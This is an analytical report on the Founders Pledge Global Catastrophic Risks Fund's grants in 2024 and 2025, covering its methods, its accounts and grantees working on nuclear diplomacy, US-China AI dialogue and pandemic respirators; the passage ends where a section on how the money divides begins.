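# Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund: its grants in 2024 and 2025

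## What is the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, and how does it make grants?

The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) is a pooled charitable fund that pays for work against nuclear war, engineered pandemics, disasters from advanced AI and other threats on that scale. Anyone can donate, and a few researchers at Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, choose where the money goes. In 2024 and 2025 they prioritized relations between the United States, China and Russia, above all unofficial talks among those countries' experts. The fund's grants over the two years totaled only about $3.25 million.

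Founders Pledge as a whole is far larger than the GCR Fund. David Goldberg began building it in 2015, by his own account in Founders Pledge's *Change and Continuity*. Its members are mostly founders of technology companies, who promise to give part of the proceeds to charity when their holdings turn into cash. They had pledged nearly $11 billion by the end of 2024, according to its *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024). The parent body is a charity in England, with subsidiaries in the United States and Germany. Members gave almost $298 million to charities in 2025, according to its *Impact Summary* (2026). The GCR Fund's grants that year equal roughly 0.5% of that amount.

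### Purpose and origin

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* defines a global catastrophic risk as a danger that could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Its examples are war between great powers, thermonuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, advanced AI and new military technologies. The fund doesn't cover climate change because Founders Pledge runs a separate fund for it.

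The fund dates from October 2022. In its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 October (christian.r, 2022, *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*), Founders Pledge promised a special emphasis on international stability and relations between great powers, meaning the strongest military states, because these relations shape several of the largest risks at once. The dangers it listed were a clash between the United States and China over Taiwan, weaknesses in the systems that control nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, far more powerful AI, and biological threats from laboratory accidents to deliberate misuse. It also wanted to pay for better methods of studying such risks, including forecasting and experimental wargames. It called international security a "current specialty" and expected the fund's expertise to widen.

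The announcement addressed both longtermists, who hold that protecting humanity's long-run future is among the most important things anyone can do, and donors who may simply want to prevent millions of deaths in their own lifetimes. Founders Pledge argued that the two aims often lead to the same grants. Its example was an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a proposed set of understandings between states about incidents involving autonomous weapons. Such an agreement might lower the danger from military AI in the near term and give later AI diplomacy something to build on. In 2023, the fund paid for a one-year project on this agreement at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*.

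Founders Pledge also presented the GCR Fund, which is meant to spend donations now, as the counterpart of its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for decades or longer and saves most of them for a future time of need.

The fund spends much of its money on diplomacy outside formal negotiations. Specialists sort diplomacy into numbered tracks. Track I is official talks between governments. In Track II, retired officials, former officers, scholars and other private experts meet unofficially and cannot commit their governments. Track 1.5 brings serving officials together with private experts. Founders Pledge often calls Track 1.5 and Track II together "backchannel diplomacy." Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* describes their purpose as sharing expertise, keeping people in contact during crises and building relationships that can inform policy.

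### How the managers choose grants

The fund mostly finds grantees itself rather than taking applications. On its donation page, Founders Pledge asks charities not to send unsolicited requests and promises to publicize any application round it might open. Founders Pledge now invites requests for funding in *Our Funds*, which covers all its pooled funds, but *Requests for funding* limits current interest to education and job training in low- and middle-income countries, which excludes work on nuclear risk or AI. In 2025, Founders Pledge and three other funders set up a consortium for nuclear projects that holds open calls, giving applicants an indirect route to funding.

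Managers generally review grant decisions every quarter, weighing the money in the fund against the opportunities they have found. They can also act between reviews if a promising project cannot wait. This means no application cycle separates one set of grants from the next, and the 2024 and 2025 "rounds" are simply the grants from those calendar years.

Founders Pledge names six considerations for judging a proposal:

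- counterfactual impact, or how much the grant changes what would have happened anyway;
- collaboration with trusted partners;
- avoidance of harm, including information hazards, which arise when true information could help someone cause damage;
- gaps that other funders have left;
- the strength of the organization;
- urgency, as when a chance to influence policy may soon close.

It lists these without weights, so an outsider cannot tell why a particular grant was chosen over others. The managers also accept what Founders Pledge calls hits-based bets on projects that may well fail but would do a great deal of good if they succeeded. The fund's record is too short to show whether the results of such bets reflect good judgment or luck.

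Legal approval is a separate step. Another team at Founders Pledge checks the recipient and confirms that the grant fits the charity's purposes. The trustees, or senior staff acting for them, then approve the grant.

Founders Pledge puts all of a donor's contribution into grants. It pays for this work, salaries and other overheads from separate donations, a little under half of which came from non-members in 2024. This benefits donors, but it also means the fund's figures leave out the cost of the research behind each grant. That cost may be considerable for a fund that actively looks for projects and makes grants of $40,000 to $400,000.

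What Founders Pledge calls active grantmaking is likely to require the most research. When the managers think a project should exist and nobody is running it, they look for a team, help design the agenda and provide the first funding. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* cites the example of the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a forum at the US National Academy of Sciences for coordinating unofficial diplomacy. The argument for this method is that a project the funder helped to invent would probably not have happened otherwise. But staff who have shaped a proposal are poorly placed to judge it impartially, and there may be a good reason why nobody else had proposed the project.

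Little outside assessment of the fund exists to compare with its own. Giving What We Can, an organization that directs donors to effective charities, explains in *Founders Pledge* that it once recommended the fund because Founders Pledge managed it. It now recommends only programs backed by evaluators it has investigated and chosen to rely on, so it no longer recommends the GCR Fund. It reports no finding against the fund's grants and still lets donors give to the fund through its platform.

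### Direct and advised grants

A direct grant comes from the GCR Fund itself, alone or alongside other donors. For an advised grant, the fund's managers find and assess the project, but outside philanthropists pay for it through their own channels. In 2023 the fund granted $322,170 directly, while advised grants came to $5.51 million, about seventeen times as much. One advised grant in January 2024 gave $2,504,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for a nuclear project, more than the fund itself had paid out in total by the end of that year.

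When it raises money, Founders Pledge does not always separate the fund's grants from advised grants. *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, an appeal for donations to the fund, includes a $200,000 grant of September 2023 to Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, among "our grants in action," although Founders Pledge classes that grant as advised. The appeal also features a $550,000 grant to Global Shield, an advocacy group. The fund and six Founders Pledge members paid for that grant together, but the appeal does not give the fund's share.

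The GCR Fund received $8.25 million and supported ten projects in 2025. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports larger totals for that year, $10.8 million in contributions and 15 grantees, because it covers the wider program. Those contributions include gifts to the Patient Philanthropy Fund and money that members gave directly to recommended charities.

### The managers

Christian Ruhl managed the fund through 2024. He had joined Founders Pledge in November 2021 from Perry World House, a global affairs think tank at the University of Pennsylvania, and had written a master's dissertation on Cold War nuclear strategy, according to Founders Pledge's *Christian Ruhl*. It is unclear when he left. Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* says he joined that grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy, in June 2025, but Founders Pledge's report on 2025 calls him co-lead of the fund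 "for 2025 & part of 2026." He may have kept some role after changing employers, or the report may be off by a year.

Libbie Prescott took over around the middle of 2025, judging by *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*, in which Founders Pledge described a project it had funded that May as recent. She has a doctorate in molecular biology from Oxford and was previously a US diplomat, a teacher at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service and a program director at the US National Academies.

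Matt Lerner, a quantitative social scientist who became head of research at Founders Pledge in July 2021, now leads the program. He works with Sammy Martin, a researcher who previously studied catastrophic AI risks, and Eli Sepulveda, a research assistant. Ruhl and Prescott, who oversaw the 2025 grants, are no longer on the listed team, so a different lead will oversee the spending of most of the money received that year.

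### The accounts

Founders Pledge has published yearly figures for 2023 and 2025 and a total for all years through 2025. Subtracting the yearly figures from the total gives the figures for 2024.

| Period | Received | Granted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $534,688 | $322,170 | Reported |
| 2024 | about $2.14 million | about $1.57 million | Derived |
| 2025 | $8,252,884 | $1,676,315 | Reported |
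| All years through 2025 | $10,926,221 | $3,573,260 | Reported |
| In hand on December 3, 2025 | $7,463,410 | | Reported |

For grants, the calculation is $3,573,260 − $1,676,315 − $322,170 = $1,574,775. This is correct only if the fund granted nothing before 2023, which is likely because Founders Pledge calls 2023 the fund's first year. The same subtraction is less reliable for receipts because the fund was already raising money in the last weeks of 2022.

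The fund's reported receipts minus its reported grants come to $7,352,961, about $110,000 less than its balance. Founders Pledge attributes the difference to exchange rates and to spending still planned for December.

Founders Pledge's earlier figures for the fund don't match the later report. *Reducing global risks*, its impact page for 2024, lists $5.1 million in contributions and $2.1 million in grants to 12 organizations and projects. If those figures cover 2024 alone, the grants are about half a million dollars too high and the contributions are more than twice what the later totals allow. If they are totals since the launch, they are still too high, because the later report implies that the fund had received only $2.67 million and granted $1.90 million by the end of 2024. The page has no footnote or cut-off date to explain the gap.

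The page may show running totals up to some point in early 2025. If so, the fund received about $2.4 million and granted about $0.2 million in the first months of that year, and the 2025 figures are large enough to include both. Founders Pledge compiled its summary of 2025 with data as of March 2026, so a similar delay a year earlier is plausible. Another possibility is that the page counts money from co-funders. The audited accounts for 2024 cannot resolve the discrepancy because they do not report the GCR Fund separately. The later figures are more reliable, since they are exact and roughly consistent with the balance.

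In 2025 the fund granted about a fifth of what it received. Founders Pledge attributes this to strong funding late in the year and says it will spend the vast majority of the money "in the coming quarters." The numbers partly support this explanation. By subtraction, the fund began 2025 with only about $0.8 million, and it granted twice that during the year. But Founders Pledge has not published receipts by month, and if $2.4 million did arrive in early 2025, the fund had more new money by spring than it granted all year. Late donations would then explain only part of the unspent balance.

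At its 2025 rate of grantmaking, the fund's December 2025 balance would last almost four and a half years. Grantmaking has since sped up, with three grants from June and July 2026 totaling about $796,000, nearly half the amount granted in all of 2025.

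## What did the fund support in 2024?

The GCR Fund's two largest known grants of 2024 paid for a campaign to put better respirators in the US emergency stockpile and a forum to coordinate unofficial diplomacy. If the fund alone paid for the forum, these two grants and a small workshop in Singapore cost it about $1.05 million, two-thirds of the roughly $1.57 million it granted that year. The rest is harder to trace because Founders Pledge itemized the fund's grants for 2025, but its review of 2024 describes only a selection, some of them paid for jointly with members.

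| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, respirator stockpiles | $539,800 | GCR Fund |
| National Academy of Sciences, Conclave | $429,085 | GCR Fund; any co-funding not stated |
| Blueprint Biosecurity, Singapore workshop | $84,000 | GCR Fund |
| Global Shield, launch | $550,000 | Six members and the fund; shares not stated |
| Carnegie Endowment, US-China AI competition | $300,000 | Several donors and the fund; shares not stated |
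| SecureBio, biological risks | Not stated | Includes the fund |
| CNAS, AI crisis preparedness | Not stated | Includes the fund |
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, launch | Not stated | Includes the fund |
| INHR, session on AI and biology | €115,000 | GCR Fund; may date from 2023 |
| Brookings, US-China AI dialogue | $100,000 | Not stated; may date from 2023 |
| Carnegie China, US-China dialogue | $100,000 | Not stated; may date from 2023 |
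| Carnegie Endowment, Averting Armageddon | $2,504,000 | Outside donors (advised grant) |

The 2024 tax return of Founders Pledge Inc, the US subsidiary, helps fill some gaps. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, labels the payments 2025, but the assets and revenue in its profile, *Founders Pledge*, match the return for the year to December 2024 in ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*. Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* also dates the payments to 2024. The return gives only the total that each recipient got from the subsidiary, which can include members' money because the subsidiary also ran a donor-advised fund, through which individual donors direct grants. For example, Blueprint Biosecurity received $297,000, but the GCR Fund's workshop grant accounts for only $84,000 of that.

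### The Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks

The Conclave grew out of complaints from current and former policymakers, who told Founders Pledge that they knew little about the unofficial talks under way and that nobody coordinated them. Organizations had started these talks independently, according to Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*. Several had invited the same leading Chinese AI experts to discuss similar topics, while other topics got no attention.

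Under the plan, the Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control hosts a meeting in Washington twice a year. It brings together the organizers and funders of US dialogues with China, Russia and India, and officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. Organizers describe what they have heard, within the confidentiality rules of each dialogue, and plan future meetings to overlap less. Officials learn how other governments see the risks and which proposals they might accept. Founders Pledge chose the Academies partly because they are nonpartisan and can work with administrations of either party.

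People speak freely in Track II dialogues because they expect discretion, which could limit how much organizers share. But Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* reports that, according to organizers, each side expects the other to brief its government. The presence of funders may be a bigger problem, because organizers compete for their money and so have a reason to present their own dialogues as successes.

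It is unclear whether the Conclave has met. Founders Pledge originally described it as a plan. In mid-2025 Founders Pledge wrote that it had "established" the forum, and by 2026 the Conclave had attracted additional funders, according to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge gave no meeting date, list of participants or outcome in either account or in its review of 2025. The meetings may be private, but a forum on this schedule should have met several times by late 2026, and Founders Pledge could report that much without breaking any confidence.

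### Carnegie's project on AI competition

In December 2024 Founders Pledge began developing a project with the Carnegie Endowment on the catastrophic risks of AI competition between the United States and China. The month before, a report to Congress had recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Founders Pledge feared that a national race to build it would produce dangerous systems.

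Carnegie was to work with AI companies and officials, hold Track II talks on extreme risks from the most advanced AI, and get safety measures into any large partnership between government and industry. The last part was a bet that, if such partnerships were coming, advice would matter most before governments and companies had settled the terms.

The $300,000 came from a group of donors and the fund. The fund's share probably belongs to 2024, because the grants itemized in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* add up to almost exactly the total for 2025 and do not include this project. The US tax return lists a $100,000 payment to Carnegie, which could equally be the fund's share or the grant to Carnegie China, a branch of the same institution. The *2025 Impact Report* gives no results from the project.

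### Global Shield

Global Shield lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes of every kind. The $550,000 grant filled an urgent funding gap and let the team launch the organization.

Founders Pledge reports more results for this grant than for any other of the year. In September 2024 Global Shield held a summit where members of Congress and representatives of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the research institute RAND discussed how to carry out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. RAND later published an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which became the basis for a Department of Homeland Security report to Congress. The order of events in Founders Pledge's account does not show that the summit influenced RAND's study, which was probably well advanced by the time of the summit.

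Global Shield also worked with Congress to require a new review of the government's continuity plans, which set out how agencies would keep operating in a disaster. This is a more direct result, but Founders Pledge doesn't name the legislation or the lawmakers, so it is hard to judge how much Global Shield contributed.

Good Ventures, a much larger funder, then awarded Global Shield $2.17 million in February 2025, according to its grant listing, *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*. Seed funders hope for this kind of follow-on grant, and it suggests that another grantmaker also thought well of the organization. Global Shield's work since early 2025 therefore owes more to Good Ventures than to the GCR Fund.

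### Talks with Chinese experts on AI

Founders Pledge lists three grants for dialogues between Americans and Chinese among those it "made or advised on":

- €115,000 to INHR, which runs international expert dialogues, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, for a session on the biological risks of AI;
- $100,000 for an AI dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank;
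- $100,000 for a dialogue run by Carnegie China.

It gives no dates, and it identifies the GCR Fund as the payer only for INHR.

Judging by the amounts, at least the INHR grant seems to date from 2023. Subtracting two grants of $100,000 from the fund's 2023 total of $322,170 leaves $122,170. That equals the INHR grant of €115,000 at about $1.062 to the euro, a rate the currency reached in autumn 2023. The match could be a coincidence, and the two $100,000 grants may not be the ones to Brookings and Carnegie China, because the fund also paid for the CNAS project on autonomous incidents in 2023. But if all three dialogue grants do date from 2023, the fund itself paid for little dialogue in 2024, and its main contribution to diplomacy that year was the Conclave.

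INHR's work continued into 2024, when it briefed policymakers on the biological risks of AI at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. The fund contributed to INHR's program, but Founders Pledge gives no separate figure for the Seoul briefing. An official who took part in the US-China sessions described them to the news site DefenseScoop. Founders Pledge does not report any policy change resulting from them.

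Founders Pledge says that Brookings's dialogue with a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing helped both sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy," which might influence official talks. Without shared definitions, two governments can agree to limit a weapon while meaning different things by it. Founders Pledge does not say whether this progress came before or after the $100,000. Its grantee database confirms that the GCR Fund has supported Brookings, but that entry could refer to a later grant. Founders Pledge does not report a result for Carnegie China.

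### AI crises and advanced chips

The fund also paid for research, helping to start a project at CNAS on preparing for AI crises, according to Giving What We Can's page on the fund. The US tax return lists $156,774 to CNAS, which may be the project's whole cost or include other gifts. Founders Pledge has not said what the project produced.

The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California studies military technologies that could threaten humanity's survival. Founders Pledge funded its launch, partly through the GCR Fund, according to Founders Pledge's database, which gives neither the amount nor the date. In early 2024 the lab presented what Founders Pledge calls the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI companies evade US export controls on advanced chips. Given that timing, Founders Pledge probably granted the money for this research before 2024. The research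 matters for any plan to govern AI through its hardware, which would fail if companies could get chips unnoticed. The lab also published work on gaps in the governance of the most capable AI models.

In mid-2025 Founders Pledge listed the Center for Responsible Innovation among recent grantees for work on AI safety, but gave no amount or date. The center is not among the fund's 2025 grantees, so any grant from the fund itself probably dates from 2024.

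### Biosecurity

The largest 2024 grant that Founders Pledge clearly attributes to the fund alone was for respirators, despite the fund's emphasis on great powers. Including the Singapore workshop, funding for protective equipment came to $623,800, or about 40% of the year's grant money.

Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* explains the reasoning. Nobody can predict which pathogen will cause the next extreme pandemic, and vaccines and drugs usually work against only one. A good respirator protects against anything that spreads through the air. Many people could stay at home, but workers who provide food, power and health care could not, and disposable N95 masks might not protect them well enough. The alternatives are reusable rubber half-masks, which fit better and last longer in storage, and powered respirators that blow filtered air to the wearer.

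The $539,800 grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pays for research and advocacy to persuade Congress to buy this equipment for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. Founders Pledge expected the grant to roughly triple what the center could spend on this goal. The project appeals to a small fund because a successful campaign would redirect public money many times larger than the grant. The center believes, after talking to experts, that the stockpile relies heavily on disposable masks, but the government does not fully disclose its contents. This could also make it hard for outsiders to confirm that the campaign had succeeded.

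Blueprint Biosecurity received $84,000 for a workshop in Singapore on similar policies for East and Southeast Asian countries that together have more than 700 million people and make much of the world's protective equipment. Founders Pledge compared the format to a Track 1.5 dialogue, so this grant has something in common with the fund's diplomatic work.

Founders Pledge promised to publish updates on both grants. Its review of 2024 mentions advocacy for stockpiling but no purchase or policy change, and its report on 2025 covers neither grant.

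SecureBio works on detecting new pathogens without knowing in advance what to look for, and briefs policymakers on engineered pandemics. Founders Pledge's database lists a contribution from the GCR Fund but does not give the amount. Founders Pledge's US subsidiary paid SecureBio a total of $342,159 in 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded SecureBio $4 million that November, according to its *SecureBio — General Support*. The fund's money could have made a large difference only if it paid for something the larger grant did not cover, and Founders Pledge does not identify any such project.

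### Averting Armageddon

The advised grant of $2,504,000 to the Carnegie Endowment in January 2024 launched Averting Armageddon, which Founders Pledge describes as a three-year project to develop and promote strategies for keeping a limited nuclear exchange from growing into a war that destroys civilization. The project includes talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts. Founders Pledge elsewhere puts the grant at $2.4 million.

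Founders Pledge lists this grant among those that donors pay for through their own channels, but the money seems to have passed through Founders Pledge. Its audited 2024 accounts, as reported to the UK regulator, show £2,079,090 (about $2.65 million) going to Carnegie. The accounts do not name the project, but no other known Carnegie grant that year is close to this size. "Advised" therefore appears to mean that the grant was made outside the GCR Fund, though not necessarily outside Founders Pledge.

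A second large grant may belong in the same category. Founders Pledge made or advised on a $3 million grant to RAND for a project on space technologies with both civilian and military uses, which also included three-way talks. Founders Pledge does not give the grant's date. The accounts list £3.19 million to RAND in 2024 and no major grant to it in 2023, which would fit a 2024 date, but again they do not name a project.

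### The missing shares

The audited accounts don't show how much the fund paid toward its joint grants, because they combine all grants under £645,000 into a single figure of £21.2 million. Every known grant from the fund is below that threshold. The US tax return is also incomplete, because some payments went to intermediaries such as Players Philanthropy Fund, which receives donations on behalf of other projects, and the English charity makes its own grants.

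After the Conclave and the two grants for protective equipment, about $522,000 of the fund's 2024 total remains. Global Shield and Carnegie's AI project together received $850,000. If both payments fell in 2024, members and other donors must have covered at least $328,000 of the $850,000, and more if the fund also paid SecureBio, CNAS or the Berkeley lab that year.

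## What did the fund support in 2025, and where did the money go?

The GCR Fund made ten grants in 2025 and spent a little over half the money on unofficial diplomacy. Its largest grant, $400,000, went to research on how to end a nuclear war. Most of the smaller grants funded work on AI.

| Recipient | Amount | What the grant pays for | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) and American Enterprise Institute (AEI) | $400,000 | Research and advocacy on ending a nuclear war | Nuclear |
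| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | New US-China-Russia dialogue | Nuclear |
| CNAS | $250,000 | Dialogue with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | AI |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China and international talks | AI |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Placement in the US government | AI |
| Institute for Security and Technology (IST) | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks | AI |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism | AI |
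| Arms Control Negotiation Academy (ACONA) | $100,000 | Training for arms control experts | AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings based on US-China talks | AI |
| Inter Mediate | about $40,000 | Talks between nuclear rivals | Nuclear |

Founders Pledge rounds these amounts, so they add up to $1.68 million, slightly more than the exact total for the year.

### Ending a nuclear war

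Security planners sometimes picture an attack as a "boom" on a timeline, with prevention to the left and everything that limits the damage to the right. In nuclear policy, the boom is the first use of a nuclear weapon. Founders Pledge argues that funders have concentrated on prevention and neglected the right of boom, so a limited exchange could grow into a full war simply because nobody had prepared a way to stop it.

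Such a war would be hard to stop even if both sides wanted to. Their leaders would have to survive, reach each other, and have some reason to believe that the other was not just buying time for another strike. Ceasefire orders would then have to reach their forces over damaged networks. The CNS-AEI project therefore studies communications and command systems along with the terms on which a war might end.

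It also studies dead hand systems, which can launch a retaliatory strike even if an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off. The Soviet Union built one, known as Perimeter. These systems are meant to deter an enemy from trying to escape retaliation by striking the leadership first. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States should have one because new Russian and Chinese weapons leave its leaders less time to react. But a dead hand could make a war harder to end. If loss of contact is one of its triggers, damaged communications could set off a launch while the leaders are alive and negotiating.

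The project was to last a year and include policy advocacy as well as research, according to Founders Pledge's grantee database. Its agenda also includes the effects of AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) and AI-assisted negotiations.

This was the fund's clearest case of active grantmaking in 2025. Christian Ruhl had written Founders Pledge's research on crisis hotlines and on "right of boom", the period after a nuclear weapon is used, and the fund developed the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of CNS. Kori Schake leads the work at AEI, a conservative think tank, which may make Republicans more receptive to the findings.

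Founders Pledge dates the grant to May 2025. In its review of that year, it describes a community of experts exploring how adversaries could negotiate peace after nuclear attacks on civilians, but it names no publication or recommendation. The review came out before the year-long project ended. The findings should be ready by now, but Founders Pledge has not described any.

### The US-China-Russia dialogue

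The fund's $250,000 grant to Pacific Forum helped launch a dialogue among American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons, grand strategy and catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge expects the experts to talk candidly about how a crisis could escalate and where command systems are vulnerable, subjects that governments find hard to raise themselves.

The case for including all three countries is that each now plans its forces with the other two in mind. In *Who Wants Stability?*, a 2026 post on Pacific Forum's own blog, Ariga argues that no stable order can rest on the United States and Russia alone as China becomes their nuclear peer. But she doubts that the three governments mean the same thing by "stability." Experts could usefully work on that disagreement before any negotiation, though they may find it is too deep for talks to help.

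Official talks among the three look unlikely for now. In February 2026 a Chinese ambassador, Shen Jian, told a disarmament conference that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join them, according to the military news site Space War. China argues that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two. An unofficial dialogue can proceed even if China maintains this objection, which makes it more valuable while official talks are blocked, though the objection could limit what Chinese participants feel free to discuss.

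Stimson Center's *The Trialogue* describes another series of unofficial meetings, held in other countries, among experts and former officials from the same three states. By supporting Pacific Forum's dialogue, the fund has therefore paid for an additional channel, perhaps one with a stronger nuclear focus.

Founders Pledge says its grants have "restarted critical conversations" among the three countries, but it gives no date, participants or outcome for a first meeting of the new dialogue. More public information is available about Pacific Forum's older US-China dialogue, the subject of the 2023 advised grant. The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026) reports that Pacific Forum's president, David Santoro, discussed the two countries' differing priorities on arms control and transparency at a meeting in January 2026.

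### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

CNAS received $250,000 for a Track II dialogue on AI among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The three Asian economies make many of the chips, and much of the chip-making equipment, that the most advanced AI requires. Founders Pledge says that rules for such AI cannot work without their cooperation, and that they had no standing forum for discussing its risks. The agenda covers biological and cyber threats, export controls and safety standards.

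*For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, makes a similar argument, pointing to Japan and South Korea's hold over parts of the supply chain. It also describes how South Korea has a statute that classifies high-impact AI, while Japan sets national goals and leaves the details to ministry guidance. Shared safety standards would have to fit both systems.

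The unofficial format suits Taiwan, which has no formal diplomatic relations with the other three. In August 2026 Taiwan News published a proposal for common standards on advanced models, a shared system for reporting serious AI incidents, and Track 1.5 and Track II talks between Taiwan and South Korea. The proposal suggests that this coordination still had to be built. Founders Pledge has reported no results from the CNAS dialogue.

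This grant fits the fund's focus on great powers less well than the Pacific Forum grant, because neither China nor Russia takes part. If the four agree on safety standards, the United States and China could build on them. But closer coordination on export controls, which mainly restrict China, could worsen the rivalry that the fund wants to reduce.

### Talks with China on AI

Three grants totaling $390,000 supported contact between American and Chinese experts on AI or helped spread the results of that contact. The largest, $200,000, went to INHR for talks on the biological risks of AI and on advanced AI, including agents and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

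INHR already had a forum for this. INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* describes a dialogue, mainly about the safety of military AI, with participants from 13 countries, including retired generals and diplomats. The dialogue's working group on AI and biology, convened in May 2024, met in Thailand, in the United States and online. Founders Pledge calls INHR's work one of the most cost-effective ways to shape international discussion of these risks, but gives no comparison of costs or results to support this.

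IST received a $140,000 planning grant to design possible US-China dialogues on AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), framed in terms that would appeal to the Trump administration.

Some exploratory work followed in April 2026, when Steven Kelly of IST and researchers from two other organizations spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing how people could lose control of advanced AI. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of lost control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that they spoke at two conferences, met officials and company representatives privately, and found a basis for structured dialogue. It doesn't mention the GCR Fund, so the fund's grant may not have paid for the trip. The conclusion about dialogue is their own reading of the meetings, and people who hope to run a dialogue have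 reason to be optimistic about one.

The fund gave the Hoover Institution at Stanford $50,000 to work with Brookings on roundtables and briefings for US officials, drawing on Brookings's talks with Tsinghua University. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds of these talks since October 2019. The grant was meant to bring the results to more policymakers, and Hoover's conservative connections may have helped with a Republican administration.

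Officials may well need the help. David Edelman, a former official who took part in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government have little time for long discussions or detailed studies and rely on outside experts to suggest directions. But he and his colleague Ryan Hass do not mention the Hoover briefings, and Founders Pledge does not say which officials attended or what they did with the advice.

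### The nuclear consortium and Inter Mediate

Founders Pledge helped set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers because many nuclear projects cost more than a single funder can provide. The other founders were Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment. They launched it in April 2025 with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

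Carnegie coordinates the Consortium's work, and each member keeps full control over its own grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. Founders Pledge says the Consortium "pools resources," but it is not a pooled fund like the GCR Fund. This arrangement lets applicants reach several funders at once, and different combinations of funders pay for different projects.

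The first open call drew nearly 500 applications. The Consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, an average of about $453,000 each, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Only three grants reached $500,000, which Axios had reported as the likely minimum.

Founders Pledge appears as a supporter of only one award, $440,000 to Inter Mediate, a British organization that mediates in international crises. The GCR Fund's $40,000 was about 9% of that award and less than 1% of the whole round. Carnegie, the only other supporter listed, presumably paid most of the rest. Founders Pledge may have contributed more by setting up the Consortium and reviewing applications, which the fund's accounts do not measure.

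Inter Mediate works with linked pairs of nuclear rivals. China shapes its nuclear forces partly in response to America's, as India does with China's and Pakistan with India's, so progress between one pair might make progress between the next easier. The fund's money supports talks between the United States and China and between China and India.

Inter Mediate can attract senior people. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, which supported the event, reports that Inter Mediate helped organize a US-China meeting in Beijing in December 2025 on nuclear deterrence, AI and crisis prevention (CUSEF, 2025). The Americans included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The meeting was the third in its series and took place before Carnegie announced the award, so the fund probably had little to do with it.

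The first round also casts some doubt on the claim that funders neglect "right of boom" work, which deals with what happens after deterrence fails. New America, a Washington think tank, won $650,000 to study whether deterrence can then be restored, more than the fund gave CNS and AEI. Founders Pledge did not support that award, though its early interest may have encouraged others. The Consortium opened a second call in April 2026, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026).

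### Training, government staff and journalism

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, received $150,000 for a 15-month government placement on AI and biosecurity, according to Founders Pledge's database. The placement is meant to ensure that someone with technical knowledge is available when the government has to make a decision quickly. Founders Pledge doesn't identify the agency or the person's duties, so outsiders can't judge how much influence the post carries.

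ACONA trains and connects arms control experts, many of whom know little about recent AI. Its $100,000 grant pays for new teaching material on advanced AI, a research group, policy briefings and a conference. ACONA scheduled the conference, *Negotiating Security Risks and Opportunities in the Era of AI*, for May 22, 2026 in Reykjavik. Only one of the four main sessions, a panel on whether AI will stabilize or destabilize arms control, had AI in its title. The others covered cooperation among smaller states, the 1986 Reykjavik summit and new ideas for arms control.

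The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, received $100,000 for about 14 stories and a year's salary for one reporter. Founders Pledge stresses that Tarbell keeps its editorial independence. This independence makes the reporting more credible, but it also means the stories may not support the fund's view of the risks.

### How the money divides

The breakdown below counts each grant in full under one subject, based on what the money was for rather than what the recipient usually does. Work on both AI and biology counts as AI. The three types of work follow Founders Pledge's grouping.

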